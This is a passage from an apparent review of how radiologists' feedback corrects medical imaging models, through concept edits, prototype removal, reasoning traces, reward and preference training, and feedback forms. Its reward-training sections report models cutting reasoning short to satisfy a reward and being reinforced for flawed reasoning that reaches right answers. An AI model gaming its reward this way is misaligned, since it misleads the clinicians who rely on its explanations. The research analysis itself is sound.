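Even without leakage, a correct edit can do harm if the radiologist leaves other errors in place. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines this problem. In the heart failure example, suppose the effusion comes from cancer and the patient's heart is normal, so the score of 0.8 for an enlarged heart was also wrong. The two errors cancelled out, and 27% was a reasonable estimate. Correcting only the effusion score raised it to 73%. If the radiologist also lowers the heart score to 0, the log-odds return to −3.5 + 2.5 = −1 and the probability to 27%.

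Researchers have designed training methods to reduce such harm. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) checks whether these methods make corrections more useful. It measures the change in $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the true label. The change counts as harm if an edit lowers $q$ and as a gain if it raises $q$. For the patient without heart failure, the first edit lowered $q$ from 0.73 to 0.27, a harm of 1.0. A model that ignored every edit would have no harm and no gain, so a low harm score is not enough to recommend a model.

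The researchers used breast ultrasound images with six groups of findings, such as the shape and margin of a lesion. One training method minimised the average loss over possible sets of corrections, and the other minimised the worst loss. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case method had less harm than the average-loss method in all 21 comparisons, but its gain was always lower by a larger amount. On one public collection, for example, harm was 0.039 lower and gain was 0.073 lower. In a further test with two corrections per image, choosing models for low harm meant that corrections turned fewer wrong diagnoses into right ones, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

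The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. The models also recognised findings poorly. On the same public collection, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every group of findings. Lai and colleagues found that the worst-case method did more harm than good only where the models predicted findings poorly, so better models might not have this problem.

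### Rejecting stored patches

Rejecting a patch in a prototype model affects every later patient. PIP-Net, one such model, works like a scoring sheet, on which each stored patch $k$ adds its similarity to the image, $s_k$, times a weight for class $c$:

$$\text{score}_c=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,s_k,\qquad w_{c,k}\ge 0.$$

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied PIP-Net to images of skin lesions, a public collection of bone X-rays, and hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. In the skin collection, half the images of benign lesions show coloured calibration patches and none of the malignant ones do, so a classifier can easily use the patches as a shortcut.

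Suppose an image shows a melanoma next to a coloured patch. The melanoma's features add 3.0 points for malignant and 1.2 for benign, and the patch adds 4.0 for benign, so the model classifies the image as benign by 5.2 to 3.0. If someone disables the prototype for coloured patches by setting its weight to zero, the model classifies the image as malignant by 3.0 to 1.2. This correction needs no retraining, but it may fail if several other prototypes also respond to the patches. Nauta and colleagues describe their work as the first to show that people can correct PIP-Net by disabling prototypes.

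Inspecting the prototypes also revealed faults in the data. In the ankle collection, one prototype that counted towards a fracture represented casts and splints. The images showing them came from follow-up visits and did not belong in the collection, so the researchers suggest removing them. Disabling the prototype would have been less precise, because it also responded to soft tissue in a few images. A trauma surgeon helped the researchers compare the hip and ankle prototypes with medical standards, and most were in medically relevant places.

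A specialist can also relabel a patch, which keeps the pattern but counts it towards a different class or finding. In a model such as *Proto-Caps*, which stores example images for named features of lung nodules, she might move an example from "sharp margin" to "blurred margin". She would relabel a useful patch that has the wrong name, but reject one that shows something irrelevant, such as a coloured sticker.

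Specialists may want to reject a large share of the patches. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained a prototype model on 1,056 mammogram images of breast masses and showed its prototypes to a radiologist with 16 years' experience. The radiologist found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only 50% of the benign ones. She also compared each of 30 test images with the prototype the model scored as most similar, and judged 20 of the pairs clinically similar.

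Carloni suggests that malignant patches are easier to learn because one suspicious feature in one view of the breast justifies further tests, while calling a mass benign requires a careful look at both views. If so, a developer should not simply delete every patch the radiologist disliked, because the model would lose half its evidence for "benign" and might call more harmless masses malignant until the developer adjusted the remaining weights. The study did not test this, since it did not feed her ratings back into the model.

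An earlier mammography model learned better prototypes from a radiologist's drawings. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary prototype model, which had high accuracy on validation images but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist on the team then marked the features that define a mass's edge on 30 of the 1,136 images, and the team retrained the model with a penalty for prototype responses outside the marks. The new model was more likely to highlight the lesion, and it classified the edges of masses as accurately as an ordinary network. It predicted malignancy from the type of edge, so a radiologist could check both the stored patch and the named finding.

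*Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts*, by Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues, describes a 2025 interface that lets doctors give feedback on PIP-Net's explanations for hip fractures. Users can accept or reject an explanation, draw a better region and look up similar training images. Most users were satisfied with the interface, but some drew regions too large and imprecise for training, and others drew them so small that the model seemed worse than it was. All the users thought that YOLO, a different type of model included for comparison, classified and explained the fractures better. The project does not report whether the users' feedback improved a model.

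### Effort and reach

The corrections differ in how often a specialist has to make them and how many patients they affect.

| Correction | Specialist's work | Patients affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a finding | Check the findings on each film | One | Recorded values in place of live edits (Koh and colleagues; Lai and colleagues) |
| Choose the findings | About 20 minutes for six labels | All | One radiologist chose them before training (Rafferty and colleagues) |
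| Mark regions for prototypes | Draw on 30 images | All | One radiologist's drawings, used in retraining (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Disable prototypes | Review the stored patches once | All | Demonstrated on PIP-Net (Nauta and colleagues) |
| Reject or redraw an explanation | Respond to each image | None until retraining | Doctors used the interface (Geerdink and colleagues) |

A radiologist who edits findings has to check all of them to avoid partial corrections. With 11 findings at five seconds each, 100 films a day would take about an hour and a half. Reviewing the 99 prototypes in the hip fracture model at 30 seconds each would take about 50 minutes, but only once. The number of prototypes varies widely, from 29 in the ankle model to 119 in the skin model, and the chest X-ray version that Wienholt and colleagues set up started with 768. Reviewers may also spend much of their time on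 useless patches. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes one mammography run in which only 16 of 48 prototypes were relevant to the lesions.

Rejecting a patch has wide effects, so a mistaken rejection can do more harm. Parise and Mac Namee, in *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning Medical Image Analysis*, point out that a patch can be useful to the model even if experts cannot interpret it. They plan a system in which specialists accept, reject or rank patches, but so far they have tested only how the model should choose images to label, with software supplying the labels. An interface should at least let specialists distinguish "this is irrelevant" from "I don't recognise this", because only the first is a reason to disable the patch.

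Specialists have chosen findings, judged patches and drawn regions, but the measured benefits of editing findings come from simulations in which every edit is correct by definition. Real edits will sometimes be wrong. The 2026 causal model recognises consolidation correctly on 85% of films. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95%, her errors are independent of the model's, and she changes the finding whenever she disagrees. She would correct the model on 0.95 × 15% = 14.25% of films and introduce an error on 0.05 × 85% = 4.25%, so about 23% of her edits would replace a correct finding with a wrong one.

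## Correcting written rationales

A radiologist can cross out "hazy opacity at the right lung base" in a written rationale and write "overlapping soft tissue, lungs clear", but the label stays the same. A concept model, by contrast, recomputes the label when she edits a score. Her correction to the rationale also won't change how the model describes the next patient's film unless a developer trains the model on it.

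### How a model writes a rationale and a label

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. One part of it converts the film into lists of numbers, and a language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the film $x$ and on all the tokens before it, so the whole text $y$ has the probability

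$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They show the model films paired with finished texts and adjust its weights so that each next token of the text, including the few that make up the label, becomes more probable.

A rationale can influence a model's answer only if the model writes the rationale first. *CheXPO* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that answers first and then explains. *CheXPO-v2* (Liang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's next model, which writes its reasoning first. Its answer can depend on that reasoning but need not, because the model still has access to the film when it writes the answer.

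Specialists can give feedback on such text by scoring it, by editing it or ranking it against another version, or by demonstrating their own reasoning on the same film. A score is quick to give, but the developer cannot tell from it which sentence was wrong. It also depends on what the specialist knows at the time. In the constructed case, the radiologist would have scored the sentence about the hazy opacity highly on the day of the X-ray and poorly after the CT scan. An edit identifies the faulty sentence and gives the developer a better version to compare with the original. A demonstration gives the model a complete text to imitate, but it does not address the model's particular mistakes, because the specialist may never have seen them.

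### Recording 501 readers

The largest set of demonstrations here is CheXthought, which Sharma and colleagues released in April 2026. It contains 103,592 reasoning traces for 50,312 chest X-rays, from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. Staff radiologists contributed about a third of the traces, and residents and fellows contributed the rest.

The readers worked in a web browser, with the usual tools for zooming and adjusting contrast. They talked through their reading while dragging the cursor over what they were describing. Software transcribed their speech live and linked each mark to the words spoken at that moment, and the readers corrected the transcript before submitting it. They had a set of headings to cover: image quality, tubes and devices, normal and abnormal observations, sources of doubt, final findings, changes since earlier films and recommended follow-up. The median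 trace has 117 words and 66 marked points.

The median time per trace was 5.3 minutes, and the middle half took between 2.5 and 9.6 minutes. Normal films took 4.8 minutes and films with fractures took 6.4. At the mean of 6.9 minutes per trace, the collection amounts to nearly 12,000 hours of work.

Cursor marks show where a reader chose to point, which only approximates where she looked. Eye-tracking records her gaze directly, but it needs special equipment and readers who are physically present. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, trained a report-writing model on gaze recordings from only five radiologists. Gaze recordings also don't capture a reader's reasons unless she explains them aloud.

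During recording, readers could open the hospital's original report on the film in a side panel after about two minutes, which affects most of the results. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a radiologist forming an impression before consulting a colleague. At least three quarters of the traces took longer than two minutes, so most readers could check their reasoning against the report before they finished.

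### How far the readers agreed

On the films with more than one reader, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.90 for pleural effusion to 0.61 for consolidation and 0.30 for pneumonia. For a rare finding, kappa is roughly the chance that a second reader reports it when the first one has. A second reader would therefore usually also report a pneumothorax, but would also report pneumonia less than a third of the time.

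The higher figures may overstate agreement, because two people who open the same report will tend to agree. They are also hard to reconcile with the study's disagreement rates on 300 held-out films, which were higher for pneumothorax (37.6%) than for pneumonia (32.6%). The low agreement figure for pneumonia is easier to believe, since a film can suggest pneumonia but seldom prove it. A developer who trains on these traces will therefore sometimes give the model two contradictory texts about the same film, both from competent readers.

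The marked regions had a mean IoU of 0.60. This measures something different from the much lower overlap between heatmaps and outlines in earlier studies, because the marks trace a reader's whole search. About a third of the searches covered roughly 12 of the 16 zones into which the researchers divided the film. The marks of two readers who both search across the chest will overlap a good deal even if the readers disagree about the disease. The median IoU was 0.62 on films without any finding, about the same as for most diseases.

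The readers' wording varied more. Two traces of the same film had an average similarity of 0.35 on a measure that credits related words as well as identical ones. Apparently, no film has a single correct rationale that a model should reproduce.

### Blind scores for people and models

Sharma and colleagues then compared the human traces with texts from OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5. They chose 300 films, half of them normal, and asked each model for reasoning under the same headings. Three staff radiologists who had not contributed to the collection scored all the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

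| Source of the text | Overall | Factuality | Localisation | Localisation on abnormal films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 4.81 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.97 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.14 | 4.19 | 3.79 | 3.42 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 4.13 | 4.12 | 4.34 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.50 | 2.96 |

Factuality scores fall with invented findings. A text with none gets 5, and one with a single minor invention gets 4. Localisation measures whether the text puts findings in the right place and on the correct side. A score of 3 means about half the locations are right, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored roughly that on abnormal films. The human lead was smaller for completeness (4.67 against 4.25 for the best model) and for whether the reasoning supported the conclusions (4.84 against 4.37).

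The comparison favoured the human readers somewhat. Most of them could consult the original report, which often included the patient's history, while the models received only the image. A panel of 20 radiologists had also reviewed the human traces. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and Sharma and colleagues expect that rankings may shift, so the scores apply only to the three models tested at the time.

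On abnormal films, the human-written traces averaged exactly 5.00 for factuality, so the raters found essentially no invented findings in them. Yet independent readers of such films often disagreed about what they showed. The raters were probably willing to accept any reasonable reading, including some they would not have made themselves. If so, a high score means that a radiologist found nothing to object to, which does not establish that the text is true. A high score also does not show whether a model's label depended on its text.

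### Training on human, synthetic and report text

Sharma and colleagues tested whether demonstrations train a model better than ordinary reports do. They trained versions of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same films with different texts, then tested them on 600 films, half of them normal, from two outside collections.

| Training text | Accuracy | Normal films | Abnormal films |
|---|---|---|---|
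| No further training | 40.3% | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Rationales by GPT 5.2 | 25.0% | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| Hospital reports | 50.5% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| Human traces | 52.3% | 55.7% | 49.0% |
| Human traces with cursor marks | 62.7% | 71.0% | 54.3% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that human reasoning improves classification compared with reports. The table supports this only weakly, because 52.3% and 50.5% are within each other's margin of error, and the model trained on reports did slightly better on abnormal films. The large gain came with the cursor marks. The best version reached 62.7%, which was not significantly better than MedGemma 1.5's 58.5% on the same films. It is also a modest result on a test where answering "normal" every time would score 50%.

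It is not clear how the marks helped. The researchers took the two versions trained on human traces and compared their Grad-CAM maps with the places the readers had marked. After correcting for what all films have in common, they found an average correlation of 0.083 for the version trained without the marks and −0.004 for the version trained with them. Training on the marks made the model more accurate but did not draw its heatmaps towards the marked places. Viviano and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between heatmaps and accuracy in work with marked regions.

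Three radiologists also scored the trained models' reasoning. The version trained on human traces alone had apparently learned to argue like a radiologist better than it had learned to diagnose. On one of the two outside collections, it scored 4.73 out of 5 for how well its reasoning supported its conclusions and 4.36 for factuality, but its accuracy was 40.3%.

Two further tests checked whether the text depended on the image. When the researchers asked for an interpretation without supplying a film, every model reported findings every time. When they blacked out the region that showed the disease, the version with cursor marks still reported the disease in 4% of cases, compared with 47.4% for MedGemma 1.5. The difference is large, but a model that rarely names a disease will also rarely name it when the region is blacked out. The version with cursor marks never reported pneumonia on the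 blacked-out films, but it had detected only 28% and 4% of pneumonias on the intact films of the two outside collections.

Corrections may teach a model more than demonstrations do, because they concern its actual errors. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a large set of corrections, though for written pathology reports instead of images. When specialists at cancer registries disagreed with a program's suggested diagnosis, they entered the right one and highlighted the words that justified it. Adding 96,679 of these highlights to a training set of 87,252 reports raised accuracy at naming the site of the cancer from 88.5% to 88.8% with one model and from 90.0% to 90.4% with another. Adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports raised it to 90.3% and 90.8%.

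A highlight averages 14 words and a report almost 600, so it is not surprising that the models learned more from the reports. The result may not hold for images, where a correction can point to something the label leaves out. It still means that a study of corrected rationales should include a group that gets more labelled cases instead, which the comparison in CheXthought lacks.

### Rewarding the findings but not the reasoning

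*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (October 2025) describes a method that needs far fewer demonstrations. A team led by the chip maker Nvidia recorded radiologists thinking aloud about 100 chest X-rays, for 7 to 12 minutes per X-ray. A language model then rewrote 100,000 existing hospital reports in the style of these recordings, and the team trained its own model, NV-Reason-CXR, on the results.

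The radiologists thus contributed a way of reasoning and the reports supplied the facts, but some of the content came from neither. In the paper's example, the report mentions a small pneumothorax, a chest tube, some fluid and an enlarged heart. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe is open and that the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs look normal. These statements are probably true, since a radiologist would usually mention a broken rib, but nobody checked them against the film. The team accepts some noise of this kind to get a larger and more varied set of rationales.

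In the second stage, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it what to write. For each film, the model writes 16 texts. A program scores them, and training makes the texts that score above the group's average more probable and the others less so. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{findings}}\times r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{length}}.$$

The first term is the IoU between the model's list of findings and the list on file. If the film shows fluid and an enlarged heart, and the model reports fluid and a pneumothorax, the lists share one finding out of three, which gives 1/3. The format term is 1 if the text has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The length term subtracts up to 1 from texts under 400 tokens. A text of 300 tokens loses 0.25, so at that length the example above would get a reward of 0.08.

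No term in the reward depends on the content of the reasoning. The team added the length penalty because the model otherwise quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was right, leaving out the normal observations, which apparently did little to earn the reward. The rewritten reports also had a limited effect, since training on four times as many made almost no difference once the model could learn from the lists of findings in the second stage. Before that stage, a model trained on 100,000 rewritten reports had an average F1 score of 0.497 across 14 findings, and one trained on 25,000 had 0.422. Afterwards, the scores were 0.600 and 0.597, respectively.

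The team then asked two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to report on ten films, eight of them abnormal. They read each film without help, then again with the model's list of findings, and finally with its full reasoning and a ready-made structured report. They rated the reasoning about 4.5 out of 5 for the correctness of its statements. For abnormal films, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes without help to 2.5 minutes with the full output.

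This study cannot show that the reasoning saved time. The radiologists received the reasoning only on their third viewing of each film, which was also the first time they could paste in a finished report. Pasting would have saved dictation even without the reasoning. A fairer comparison would vary the order and offer the structured report both with and without the reasoning. The study also did not measure whether the final reports were more accurate. The radiologists agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but people who have accepted a wrong suggestion usually do not know it. With two radiologists and ten films, even a well-ordered study could have detected only very large effects.

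The paper also describes a case in which the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. The written answer names the object behind the possible shortcut, whereas Wienholt and colleagues had to infer the same shortcut from the position of a heatmap. The answer still needs testing, because the model wrote it after the diagnosis. The reward could not have prevented such reasoning, because on any training film with both a drain and a pneumothorax, a model that infers the pneumothorax from the drain receives the same reward as one that detects the air.

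### Preference training and its substitutes for experts

Preference training uses pairs of texts, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation, the commonest simple version, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_0$, and trains the model $\pi$ to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

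where $y^+$ is the preferred text, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the preferred text by 5 and lowers that of the rejected text by 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.31. The model learns from the contrast, so a pair that differs in a single phrase can teach it about that phrase.

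Ideally, a radiologist would choose the better text in each pair or edit the model's output to produce a better one. This is expensive. It is also risky, because readers in earlier experiments tended to accept wrong labels when the text was good, so a model trained on radiologists' choices might learn to persuade readers even when its label is wrong.

*CheXPO* uses a program instead of a radiologist to build pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The preferred texts are rationales that GPT-4o wrote from the known answer and the hospital report. When the model's answer is wrong, its text becomes the rejected one. When the answer is right but the model's confidence was low, the program changes a key fact, such as "left" to "right" or "pneumonia" to "pulmonary edema", and uses an existing rationale that resembles the altered text as the rejected one. With 30,000 pairs, accuracy on questions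 about chest X-rays rose from 73.2% to 79.7%.

Liang and colleagues scored only the short answer, so the figures do not show whether the explanations improved. The altered facts sensibly concentrate on the kinds of mistake the model made most often, but they train it to tell right statements from wrong ones. A radiologist might accept every statement in a rationale and still reject it because a chest drain is not evidence of a pneumothorax, and the program would have no pair for that objection.

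*CheXPO-v2* switched to rewards and also examined the reasoning. GPT-4o compared each rationale with a reference text and judged it correct, partly wrong or wrong.

| Reward | Right answers | Right answer, correct reasoning | Right answer, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 75.2% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 41.5% | 39.0% |
| Right answer and matching facts | 82.8% | 48.7% | 34.2% |

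Rewarding only the answer made the model right more often, but fewer of its texts had both a right answer and correct reasoning. The arithmetic of the reward makes this possible. Suppose that the model writes eight rationales for a film. Two reach the right answer by good reasoning, four reach it by bad reasoning, and two are wrong. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each of the six right answers then gets the same positive weight,

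$$\frac{1-0.75}{0.43}\approx 0.58,$$

so training reinforces each bad argument as strongly as each good one, and in this group there are twice as many bad ones.

The third row adds a reward for the reasoning. Software extracts medical terms and simple relations, such as "tube, located at, right apex", from each rationale and measures their overlap with those in the reference text. This raised the number of right answers with correct reasoning. But the share of right answers that had correct reasoning was 59% after fine-tuning, 52% with the answer reward, and 59% with the combined reward. The extra reward seems to have returned the share to its level after fine-tuning without raising it further.

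Even this depends on GPT-4o, which wrote the reference texts from hospital reports and then served as the judge. Liang and colleagues report no check by a radiologist. Matching a single reference also penalises sound reasoning that differs from it. Many radiologists would probably receive low rewards, given how differently the readers in CheXthought described the same film.

### Training the text to match the classifier

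All these methods push the text towards what a radiologist would write. If the classifier has learned to rely on the letter R, they still produce a convincing sentence about the lungs. *WeNLEX* (2026) instead trains the text to reflect the classifier. The paper points out that ordinary training on human explanations assumes that the model reasons as people do, which is least likely when the model is wrong.

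A text generator writes one sentence for each disease that the classifier reports, and another network turns each sentence into an artificial X-ray. When the classifier processes each artificial X-ray, its internal features should be nearly the same as for the real X-ray, and it should repeat its original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

The method needs only about five explanations from clinicians for each disease. Training keeps the generated sentences similar to these as a group but does not tie any sentence to a particular film. Using 20 explanations instead of five brought no clear benefit.

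The evidence that this makes explanations more faithful is mixed. In one test, another model located the region that each sentence described, and the researchers covered that region to see whether the classifier changed its answer. The answer changed for 91.5% of WeNLEX's sentences when the classifier had been trained beforehand, and for 95.7% when the team trained the two together. An earlier method, which learns from one human explanation per film, reached 97.6%. WeNLEX did slightly better on a test of whether the sentences mentioned the evidence findings that the classifier had predicted, but both methods scored only about 10 out of 100. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier method came with its own classifier, and because a vague sentence can cause a larger area to be covered, which changes more answers. No radiologist rated any of the texts.

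The method also has a weakness similar to leakage in concept models. During training, the generator passes on a list of 768 numbers that represents the sentence, and the artificial X-ray is generated from those numbers. Another network decodes the list into words only later, so the numbers may carry information about the film that is missing from the sentence.

The two goals also conflict. When the researchers added the requirement to reproduce the classifier's features, the sentences matched its predicted evidence better but resembled clinicians' explanations less. In the constructed case, a faithful sentence would mention a metal letter over the shoulder. The clinicians' five explanations for pneumonia would probably not mention one, so the part of the training that makes sentences sound like radiology would discourage the sentence the developer needs.

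## Designing the feedback process

A radiologist who objects to an explanation during a working day has perhaps half a minute to say why, and the developer may not read her answer until weeks later. The questions she is asked and what she sees before answering them largely determine what the developer can learn.

### What specialists ask for

For *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from one university's hospitals answered 30 questions. Forty-two of the 46 said they could trust a model only if it was explainable. Yet most also said a model as good as a radiologist could have a place in their work without explanations. These answers are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that radiologists want explanations even when they could work without them.

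Among radiologists with more than ten years' experience, 86% wanted a model to use standard scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS scale for breast findings. No trainee chose this option. The senior group had only about 14 members, but the gap is too wide to be chance. A feedback form that offers standard terms would therefore suit the people whose corrections are probably most valuable. The same share of senior radiologists worried about bias in the training data, but only half of them thought that an explainable model would reveal it better, and the tests with planted shortcuts give some reason for that doubt.

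Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, watched specialists at work as well as asking for their opinions. Ten nuclear medicine radiologists from eight UK institutions judged how far lung cancers had spread, using PET-CT scans, which combine CT with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar. For each of three patients, the radiologists gave their own answer, then saw an AI recommendation, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each step. The explanations were a heatmap, a plot of learned features and a decision tree. A consultant radiologist had written all the recommendations and explanations, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to create disagreements they could observe.

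The radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt a system with any of the three explanations than one without. Six liked the heatmap best, mainly because it was easy to use. The usefulness ratings are weaker evidence, because the statistical test compared them with 1, the lowest point on the scale, so no rating could have counted against an explanation. In about 30 readings, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation.

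The participants also often blamed the explanation for faults in the AI's logic. One feature plot showed that the simulated AI used an oversimplified rule based on distance from the main tumour. Radiologists criticised plots of this kind as clinically irrelevant, although these plots were good at exposing such flaws. A developer who received only the low scores might have replaced the plot without correcting the rule.

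*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand, each of whom had used chest X-ray AI for four years. They called a feedback function a "must-have", mainly because of recurring errors, such as the AI reporting nipple shadows or heart monitor leads as disease. They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, point to the error and add an optional short comment. The ten AI experts in the same study wanted more detail, including the type of error and its cause, but one warned that one extra click per film becomes 100 clicks over 100 films. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day, so a 30-second form on every film would take each of them about 15 minutes a day.

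The feedback form does not need to appear with every X-ray. In a survey for *CheXplain* (2020), 39 doctors who order X-rays said they would want an explanation from an AI mostly when they thought the AI was wrong or were unsure whether they or the AI was right. A system can keep the explanation one click away and open the form only when the doctor disagrees or the X-ray belongs to a planned sample.

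### Feedback tools already in hospitals

Few publications describe deployed tools that collect radiologists' feedback, and these mostly concern feedback on the AI's findings and measurements. Hardly any publications describe how specialists correct explanations in routine care.

Many hospitals do not yet monitor their AI. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Others saved odd cases in a shared folder or scanned a QR code that opened a form. One said the vendor had provided no way to send feedback. Several lacked time for monitoring, and one had done it unpaid.

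Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, give the most detailed figures. Their software runs AI models inside a hospital and lets doctors rate any result in the viewer they already use. At the Montreal Heart Institute, doctors submitted 638 ratings in 13 weeks, covering 14.9% of the reports, and 78.1% were positive. A negative rating opened a fixed list of reasons:

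| Reason for a negative rating | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement about a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong image series or wrong side | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

The list separates problems that different people need to solve. A wrong series may be a fault in how the software selects images, and unclear text may need only a new template. The approval rate rose over the 13 weeks, but this could be because dissatisfied doctors stopped rating.

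A hospital in Oslo retrained a model on its radiologists' corrections. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which outlines bleeding on CT scans of the head. In a three-month live test, it processed scans from 2,167 patients, 154 of whom had a bleed. Radiologists marked false alarms and missed bleeds and redrew faulty outlines. After the team added 40 of the corrected cases to the training data, the share of bleeds detected in the live test rose from 83.1% to 90.3%.

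That rise amounts to 11 more bleeds out of 154. The live test set contained as many bleeds as the hospital confirmed during the whole study, so it may have included the 40 cases used for retraining. If so, these could account for the entire improvement. On a separate test set that the team had kept out of training, the new version found the only bleed, out of 70, that the old version had missed, but it raised six more false alarms among 150 scans without a bleed. The study also had no comparison model trained on 40 ordinary new cases, so it cannot separate the effect of the corrections from that of the extra data.

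Two other systems show how feedback can reach developers. The system in *AI-Driven MRI Spine Pathology Detection* (2025) records whether the radiologist confirmed, changed or rejected each prediction and uses the record for further training. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes an online form and weekly meetings of radiologists, researchers and information services staff. A meeting takes more time, but it lets a developer ask what the radiologist meant.

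### Reading before the machine

If a radiologist sees the AI's label first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she would have reached the same conclusion alone. One Thai radiologist said that some doctors are afraid to argue with the AI and accept its answer even when it is wrong. A feedback system should therefore store her own reading before it shows her anything else.

Several of the Thai radiologists already work this way. They look at the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, check the AI's output and go back to the film. Many wanted a button to switch the heatmap on and off. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a similar sequence with radiographers and students, who judged bone X-rays first without AI, then with a heatmap, then with the AI's diagnosis. The AI's feedback improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong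 or when students read films that showed disease.

The order used in the PET-CT study seems best for reviewing explanations. The specialist gives her own answer, then sees the label, and then sees the explanation. If she changes her mind before seeing the explanation, it cannot be the cause. This recommendation is based on reasoning, since none of these studies compared the order with its reverse. The full sequence also takes time, which would defeat the purpose of an urgent alert, such as one for a collapsed lung. A hospital could show alerts immediately and use the full sequence only for the films it has chosen for review.

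### Separate questions

A single score mixes up the label, the explanation and the specialist's guess about the model. A short form can separate them:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the label right? | Yes, no, cannot tell from this film |
| Is what the explanation conveys about the film true? | Yes, partly, no |
| What is wrong with the explanation? | Wrong place, too diffuse, leaves something out, gives no reason, other |
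| What is at the marked place, and where should the mark be? | A term from a list, and a click on the film |
| Did the explanation change your reading? | No, yes |

The first two answers let a developer sort cases into the four combinations that Kayser and colleagues used, including the dangerous one, a wrong label with a convincing explanation. The answer about the marked place is the most useful for finding a shortcut, because it identifies something the developer can cover or remove. A free comment box is also worth adding there, though Kadoury and colleagues warn that free text alone is not enough for recalibration or fairness monitoring.

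Radiologists cannot tell by looking whether the model used the right evidence, so the form should not ask them. When the PET-CT participants tried to judge this, they often blamed the wrong part.

### Which films to review

Most hospitals that collect feedback let doctors decide when to give it. This finds striking errors with little effort but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. A radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues said of agree/disagree buttons that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Kadoury and colleagues also found that doctors reviewed cases of disagreement more often than others.

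Ratings can overstate an AI's error rate if doctors rate wrong reports more often than right ones. Suppose that an AI produces 1,000 reports and 100 are wrong. Doctors rate half of the wrong ones negatively and 11% of the right ones positively, which gives 50 negative and 99 positive ratings. They have then rated 14.9% of the reports, the same share as in Montreal, and 34% of the ratings are negative, although only 10% of the reports are wrong. Ratings can also understate the error rate, because a doctor who is misled by a wrong report will rate it as right.

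A random sample avoids the problem of who chooses to click. If a fault affects 2% of films, the chance that $n$ random films include at least one instance is $1-0.98^n$. For this to reach 95%,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3,$$

so the hospital needs 149 films, ideally from 149 different patients. The calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise the fault. If they recognise it half the time, the 2% becomes 1% and the number rises to 299.

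A sample of 149 films contains, on average, about three instances of such a fault. If reviewers also object to 5% of the sound explanations, they will raise about seven false alarms. Their objections are therefore suspicions for the developer to test. The sample should include films that the model labelled correctly, because a model that relies on a shortcut often still gives the right answer.

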